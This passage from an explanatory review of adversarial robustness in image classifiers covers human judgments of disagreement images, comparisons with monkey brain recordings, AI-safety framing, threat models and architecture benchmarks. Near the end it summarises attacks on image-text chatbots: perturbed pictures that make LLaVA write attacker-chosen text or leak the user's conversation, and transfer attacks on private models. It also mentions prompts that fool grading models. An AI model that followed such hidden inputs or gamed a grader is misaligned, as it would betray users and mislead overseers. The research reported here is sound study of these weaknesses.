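where p₁(A | x) is the first network's probability for its target A, and p₂(B | x) is the second's for its target B. The sum is small only if both networks are confident in their conflicting answers.

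The search adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs, rather than changing pixels directly. The results therefore contained object-like forms instead of noise. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 candidates per round, for up to 500 rounds, and shifted the search towards the best ones. It needed only the classifiers' outputs, so hidden gradients could not distort the search.

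Four networks form six pairs, and eight classes give 56 ordered pairs of targets. The team ran at least eight searches for each combination of network pair and target pair and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement, which gives 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people then judged 168 images each, so every image received ten judgments. For each image, people chose between the two target classes, with no time limit, and stated how confident they were.

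| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101, on images made to set it against another network | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, same test | 50.8% |
| Swin-L, same test | 49.3% |
| ViT-B, same test | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine people | 85.0–86.8% |
| The four networks, on images made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, average | 67.3% |
| Another single person, average | 81.3% |

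Even when all ten people gave the same answer for an image, the four networks agreed with them only 45.3 to 54.5% of the time, so the disagreement was not simply due to ambiguous images. When Reznik and colleagues took confidence into account, they found a weak match with people for the two convolutional networks and no clear match for the transformers.

However, the way the team made the images fixes the average of the first four figures. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other, and the pair's agreement rates add up to 100%. The four networks therefore have to average about 50%, however well they match people on other images. One network could still have scored well above the others. In simulations where people's choices followed one network's probabilities, that network's agreement rate was 85.5 to 87.9%, but none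 of the four stood out in the real experiment.

The search was also designed to select the networks' most extreme disagreements. As with ImageNet-A, the score therefore reflects this selection and does not measure how often a robust network generally disagrees with people.

The 17 other robust networks are a fairer comparison because they were not used to make or select the images. Their agreement with individual people ranged from 60.7 to 73.2%. The average, 67.3%, was 14.0 points below the agreement between two people (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0). Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50% agreement, so the average was only a little more than halfway from chance to the human level. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people more often.

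Even this comparison somewhat favours people. The 17 networks learned from data similar to that used for the original four, and several have related designs, so they may share weaknesses that the search exploited. Nobody searched for images on which two people would disagree. The gap could therefore be smaller on ordinary photographs.

All 21 networks were robust and the team did not compare them with standard ones, so the result does not contradict the evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision. In an earlier study of MNIST and CIFAR-10 by Tal Golan and colleagues, when a robust network and a standard one classified an image differently, people usually agreed with the robust one. Adversarial training directly constrains a network's classifications only within a small distance of its training photographs, and most of the images BigGAN can generate lie outside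 that range.

### Comparisons with activity in the brain

Recordings from monkeys show a mismatch on less unusual images too. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) used recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. For two classes, such as cars and planes, they found the combination of nerve-cell responses that best separates them and used it to score each picture. They did the same with each network's activations, then correlated the monkey and network scores within each class. A high correlation means that the cars with the most planelike scores are largely the same for the monkey and the network.

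The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. The correlation between monkeys and networks averaged 0.29 for 43 networks with standard training and 0.27 for nine with adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks correlated strongly with each other, at 0.69, so they had become more similar to each other but not to the monkeys. Among the standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy matched the monkeys less well. The correlation between monkeys is uncertain because it comes from only two animals, with 100 recorded cells from each.

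Robust networks do better in tests of the effects of designed changes. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues in which adversarially trained networks worked better than standard ones for designing images that control activity in the primate visual cortex. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used networks to model human brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Tiny perturbations revealed brain-like patterns of sensitivity in the robust models but not in the standard ones. The study used existing brain scans, so it did not test how people's brains respond to the altered images.

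## Why these networks became the standard test subjects, and whether the findings carry over

Researchers attack ResNet-50 so often mainly because it is convenient. Anyone can download it, compute its gradients and compare the results with years of earlier work. Some researchers also treat small image changes as a simple version of problems that matter in more capable AI systems. The central weakness, a collapse in accuracy under small worst-case changes, also affects newer convolutional networks, transformers and models that combine images with text. How far training can repair it depends at least as much on the training recipe as on the architecture.

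### Public weights and shared scores

White-box attacks need the network's weights. Anyone can download ResNet-50's weights from PyTorch, whereas the companies behind the most capable AI models mostly keep theirs private. Computing a gradient takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as classifying a photograph, so a 100-step PGD attack on ResNet-50 needs just over a trillion multiplications and additions. A modern graphics processor can do that in less than a second, so a small university group can attack thousands of photographs.

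Shared rules for testing came later. *RoBIC* (2021), which proposed a common benchmark, repeats the cliché that "no two papers report the same statistics for the same attack". An attack's strength depends on many settings, and papers rarely stated them. RobustBench fixed the allowed size of the input changes, the attack and the test images, and several free toolkits now supply the code. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists nine such toolkits besides its own. A new attack is easiest to judge on a network whose score is already known, so each study gives later researchers a reason to use the same network.

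Researchers still commonly use residual networks as test subjects in 2026. Shirian and colleagues report 18 main combinations of attack, network and dataset for their L1 attacks. Fifteen use a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 or a Wide ResNet, and the other three use a vision transformer. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) note in *NERO-Net* that studies of architecture and robustness tend to examine a single family of networks, usually residual ones.

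### Image classifiers as a simple case for AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". One of its five research problems is distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used. ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C are small, measurable examples of this. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments for AI agents, covers both distributional shift and robustness to adversaries, and cites Szegedy's paper on adversarial examples for the second. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) pairs specific causes of shift with specific safety problems so that researchers can adapt methods from one field to the other.

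*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) lists robustness as one of four main problems and describes it as "withstanding hazards". Hendrycks's summary, *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021), states the aim as systems "less vulnerable to extreme hazards and to adversarial threats". His case also covers proxies, because developers often train an AI system to score well with a second model that stands in for human judgment. The system in training then acts as an attacker, since it searches for any output that the second model rates highly, whether or not a person would. In a comment for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Hendrycks concluded that models encoding proxies "must become more robust to optimizers".

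Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". They argue that making models behave well on every possible input, text as well as images, may be even harder than robust image classification, which researchers have not achieved in more than a decade. They also cite a 2024 study by Yamamura and Ganguli, who found prompts that fooled language models into giving better grades, a failure close to the one Hendrycks has in mind.

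Arguments that these findings carry over to other kinds of models rely on analogy. A defence that protects ResNet-50 against pixel changes of up to 4/255 may not help a model that grades another model's answers, because changes to those answers are not limited to small ones.

### Whether attackers need small changes

Many papers on defences justify their work by the danger to real systems, such as self-driving cars. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined that claim and found little support for it. They sorted attackers by what they are free to do:

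- An attacker limited to indistinguishable changes receives an image and must alter it without anyone being able to notice. The team looked for a real product or service where this limit made sense and found no compelling example.
- An attacker who must preserve content can make obvious changes. Someone streaming a boxing match illegally can crop or re-film the picture, because the viewers will put up with it.
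- An attacker who must avoid suspicion can start from anything. A person banned from a building can wear any disguise that the guards accept as a normal face.
- An attacker with a required payload, such as a spammer, can build the message from scratch around the advertisement.
- An attacker with no constraint can present anything at all, for example to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition.

More than fifty papers had used the first kind of attacker or something close to it, and measured what people notice with a norm. The norm is a poor measure even of this, since shifting an image by one pixel is barely visible but is a large change under the norm.

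The best-known example in this literature is a stop sign subtly altered so that a car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Both are easier, need no knowledge of machine learning and work from every angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since signs blow over in the wind.

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the network misclassifies one. Adversarial training usually makes this attack easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Resistance to small changes also did not extend to large, harmless ones. Mądry's MNIST network, then the best defence on that dataset, classified no digits correctly when the team altered only the background around them. Drawing a line across the digit at a random position and angle also caused a misclassification,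 after a median of six tries.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this. He thought the number of possible errors mattered less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. FGSM finds an error in most undefended networks with one gradient. He proposed choosing a defence by estimating how often attackers will be present.

The averages for Bunzel's 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks give a rough answer. They lose 8.52 points of clean accuracy and keep 46.69% accuracy under attack, where standard networks keep almost none. If a share q of all images comes from an attacker, the defended network makes fewer errors overall when

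46.69q > 8.52(1 − q),

which means when q is above about 15%. Few image classifiers face attacks that often, though a single error can be far more costly in some uses than in others.

The critique is strong against claims that a small-norm defence makes a product secure. It is weaker against using small input changes to study how networks work, which Goodfellow defended as basic research. Szegedy's original experiment had no security motive either.

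### Short paths and skip connections

Some properties of ResNet-50 are specific to residual networks, such as the many paths a signal can take through or around the blocks. Andreas Veit and colleagues (2016) found that in a 110-layer ResNet, most of the gradient during training came through paths only 10 to 34 layers deep, because the gradient shrinks with every block it crosses. In ResNet-50, 92% of the paths pass through 5 to 11 of the 16 blocks.

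This makes a residual network resemble an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. In an ensemble, correct predictions can outweigh one model's error, but the paths through a residual network share most of their weights, so they can fail together. A standard ResNet-50 still loses most of its accuracy under attack.

Dongxian Wu and colleagues (2020) showed that the shortcuts can even help an attacker. Their attack keeps the shortcut's part of each block's gradient whole but shrinks the part from the layers, F′(x), so that the block's derivative becomes

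1 + γF′(x)

with γ between 0 and 1. A path through k blocks then counts γ^k times as much as before. With γ = 0.5, a path through eight blocks keeps 1/256 of its weight, so the attack relies mainly on gradients that travelled along the shortcuts. The resulting adversarial examples fooled other networks much more often than those from the ordinary gradient, including networks without shortcuts. The longer paths presumably carry more of what is peculiar to one set of weights.

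The result means that attacks built on residual networks transfer unusually well to other models, but not that residual networks are unusually easy to attack, since AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have no shortcuts, were the first networks fooled by adversarial examples on ImageNet.

### Depth, width and activation functions

Design choices within the residual family also affect robustness, at least in adversarially trained networks. Valentim and colleagues summarise a study in which making the last stage of a Wide ResNet shallower and narrower could improve robustness. So although larger networks are usually more robust, adding capacity does not help in every part of the network.

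The activation function has a larger effect on ResNet-50. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero, so the gradient can change abruptly when the image changes slightly. Adversarial training uses gradients both to find the attack and to adjust the weights. In 2020 Cihang Xie and colleagues replaced the ReLU with smooth functions during this training. ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 33.0% to 42.3%, and its accuracy on unaltered images rose by 0.9 points.

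Valentim and colleagues object that studies of adversarially trained networks reveal little about what the architecture does without that training. They used an evolutionary search to vary the layers and connections of convolutional networks over many generations, and gave every candidate only standard training on CIFAR-10. The best design reached 93% clean accuracy and 47% under FGSM, a weak one-step attack. They chose FGSM partly because a stronger attack would probably have reduced every candidate's accuracy to nearly zero, leaving no basis for selection. After adversarial training, the design reached about 40% under AutoAttack. Architecture can make a network somewhat harder to attack in one step, but nobody has found a design that resists strong attacks with standard training alone.

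### Convolutional networks and transformers

Several early papers reported that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, while others found no difference. Yutong Bai and colleagues (2021) suspected that unequal training explained much of the disagreement. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, after similar adversarial training at 4/255. Both classified about 67% of clean images correctly, but under AutoAttack ResNet-50 scored about 26% and DeiT-S about 35.5%. When they replaced ResNet-50's ReLU with GELU, the smooth activation function that transformers use, its AutoAttack score rose to about 35.5%, so the activation function accounted for the whole gap.

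*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents ARES-Bench, a broader comparison of 55 ImageNet models. The table shows some of its adversarially trained networks. Swin is a transformer that starts with a fine grid and makes it coarser in stages, as a convolutional network does, while ViT keeps the same grid throughout.

| Network | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
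|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 26 million | 67.0% | 34.1% |
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 88 million | 77.2% | 56.8% |
| Swin-B | transformer | 88 million | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | transformer | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

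At equal size, ConvNeXt and Swin are within about two points of each other in robustness, and ConvNeXt-B beats ViT-B/16 by seven. Swin-L, a transformer, is 20 points more robust than ResNet-101, but it has more than four times as many parameters, so architecture may not explain the whole gap. The figures come from 1,000 photographs, so each is uncertain by about 3 points either way, and the small differences between ConvNeXt and Swin may be chance.

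Whether a network uses convolution or attention therefore explains little. Liu and colleagues credit features that modern designs of both kinds share, such as cutting the input into patches and using fewer activation and normalisation layers. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test those features one at a time.

The networks' training methods also differed. According to Reznik and colleagues, who reused four of the networks, ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule with ordinary gradient descent, while the other three had 300 passes through the data, a newer optimiser and stronger augmentation. In one experiment, Swin-S, which is about the size of ResNet-101, scored 48.7% under AutoAttack without extra training techniques and 55.6% with random image changes, Mixup, label smoothing and averaging of the weights over time. Mixup alone contributed 5.2 points. These additions accounted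 for about half of Swin-S's lead over ResNet-101.

Mao and colleagues independently trained several of the same architectures and tested them at the same budget on 5,000 images. Their ResNet-101 scored 41.04%, close to the ARES figure. Their ViT-B/16 scored only 43.04%, and their Swin-B scored 47.42%, ten points below the Swin-B in ARES-Bench. The difference between the two Swin-B networks is larger than most of the differences between architectures.

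The ranking can also change with the perturbation budget. ARES-Bench includes one ResNet-152 trained against changes of 4/255 and another, with an added denoising step, trained against 16/255. The first is more accurate at 4/255 (46.7% versus 41.0%), but the second is more accurate at 8/255. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the earlier contradictory findings about transformers to differences in budget, and recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets.

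### Which other results hold for newer networks

Attacks transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, but less well than within each kind. An attacker who could develop attacks only on ResNet-50 would therefore have less success against a transformer than against another convolutional network, but using a different architecture is still a weak defence. In ARES-Bench, adversarial examples made on ConvNeXt were the most effective against other standard networks.

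Adversarial training also has a mixed effect on ordinary images in both kinds of network. On ObjectNet, which has photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.9% to 9.1% and Swin-B's from 25.5% to 15.5%. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, cartoons and other artistic depictions of the classes, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 35.4% to 40.3% and Swin-B's from 46.6% to 53.5%. The training seems to have made both networks rely more on shape, which helps with drawings but not with unusual viewpoints. ViT-B/16 was an exception, since its average accuracy over ten test sets rose from 35.8% to 39.1%. Its standard version was weak and had been trained only on ImageNet, and the adversarial examples may have served as extra training data.

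Other failures were more specific to older networks. The standard ResNet-50 scores 0.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen partly because ResNet-50 misclassified them. A standard ConvNeXt-L scores 41.3%, or 59.8% if it is first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. None of these scores involves an attack. Newer networks are much better at classifying difficult photographs, but this progress did not make them robust to worst-case changes.

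### Image-text models

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. One network turns the image into a vector, another does the same for each candidate text, and the label is the text whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. This similarity is differentiable with respect to the pixels, so PGD works as it does on ResNet-50. The attacker raises the image's similarity to a chosen text, such as "a photo of a dog". Fort demonstrated such attacks in 2021. Salvatore and colleagues later altered random noise until its similarity to their chosen texts exceeded 0.6, while real photographs typically reach about 0.3 with a matching description.

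CLIP also has a weakness that ResNet-50 lacks. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The model had learned to recognize written words, and the label influenced its classification more than the apple did. An attacker using this method needs no gradients and doesn't have to keep the change to the image small, which fits Gilmer's view of how real attackers would behave.

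Liu and colleagues found that CLIP's weights, though trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, were a worse starting point for adversarial training than random weights. A ViT-B/16 that started from CLIP's image network reached 42.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.7% from random weights. Its clean accuracy was also lower, at 69.0% compared with 74.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that training had to largely rebuild the image network once it was separated from the text.

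Chatbots that accept images often contain an image network like CLIP's, and they share its sensitivity to small changes. Luke Bailey and colleagues (2023) attacked LLaVA, an open model of this type. Small changes to a picture could make it write text the attacker chose or reveal parts of the user's conversation, with success rates above 80%. This is a more realistic use of inconspicuous changes than the stop sign, because an attacker might want a person to pass on a picture without suspecting anything. However, an attacker can also hide plain-text instructions in a web page.

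Perturbations also transfer to private models. Zhaoyi Li and colleagues (2025) used open image-text models to make perturbations, then sent the altered pictures to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, three OpenAI models whose weights are not public. In more than 90% of cases, by the team's automatic scoring, the models described the content of a different picture that the attackers had chosen. Each pixel value could change by up to 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the success rate describes the systems of early 2025.

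### Single tries and consistent answers

An average score can also hide unreliable behaviour when nobody is attacking the model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those in each family share the same task but differ in names, layout or visual details.

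Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. With five right answers out of six, ordinary accuracy is 83%, but this figure is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying it over the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right, which the team calls "family pass^4".

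| Model | Single try | Same question, four times | Whole family, 16 answers | Whole family, vision questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

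Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on whole families. Refusals account for 4.4 points of its shortfall. The gap inevitably widens somewhat, since a model with an independent 98% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row right only 72% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better than that because it fails nearly the same questions on every attempt and answers the others correctly almost every time.

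Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, a filter much like ImageNet-A's, so the questions are not a fair sample of easy tasks. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models get on a single try.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. Letting a model reason for longer helped far less on vision tasks than on text. For Gemini 4 Carbon, longer reasoning raised the whole-family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

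The test involves no attack, and its variants can change the correct answer, so its scores are not comparable with robust accuracy. The results still resemble the older ones. When one of the 12 best models failed within a family of four variants, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly all six times. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once, while the other three caused few errors.
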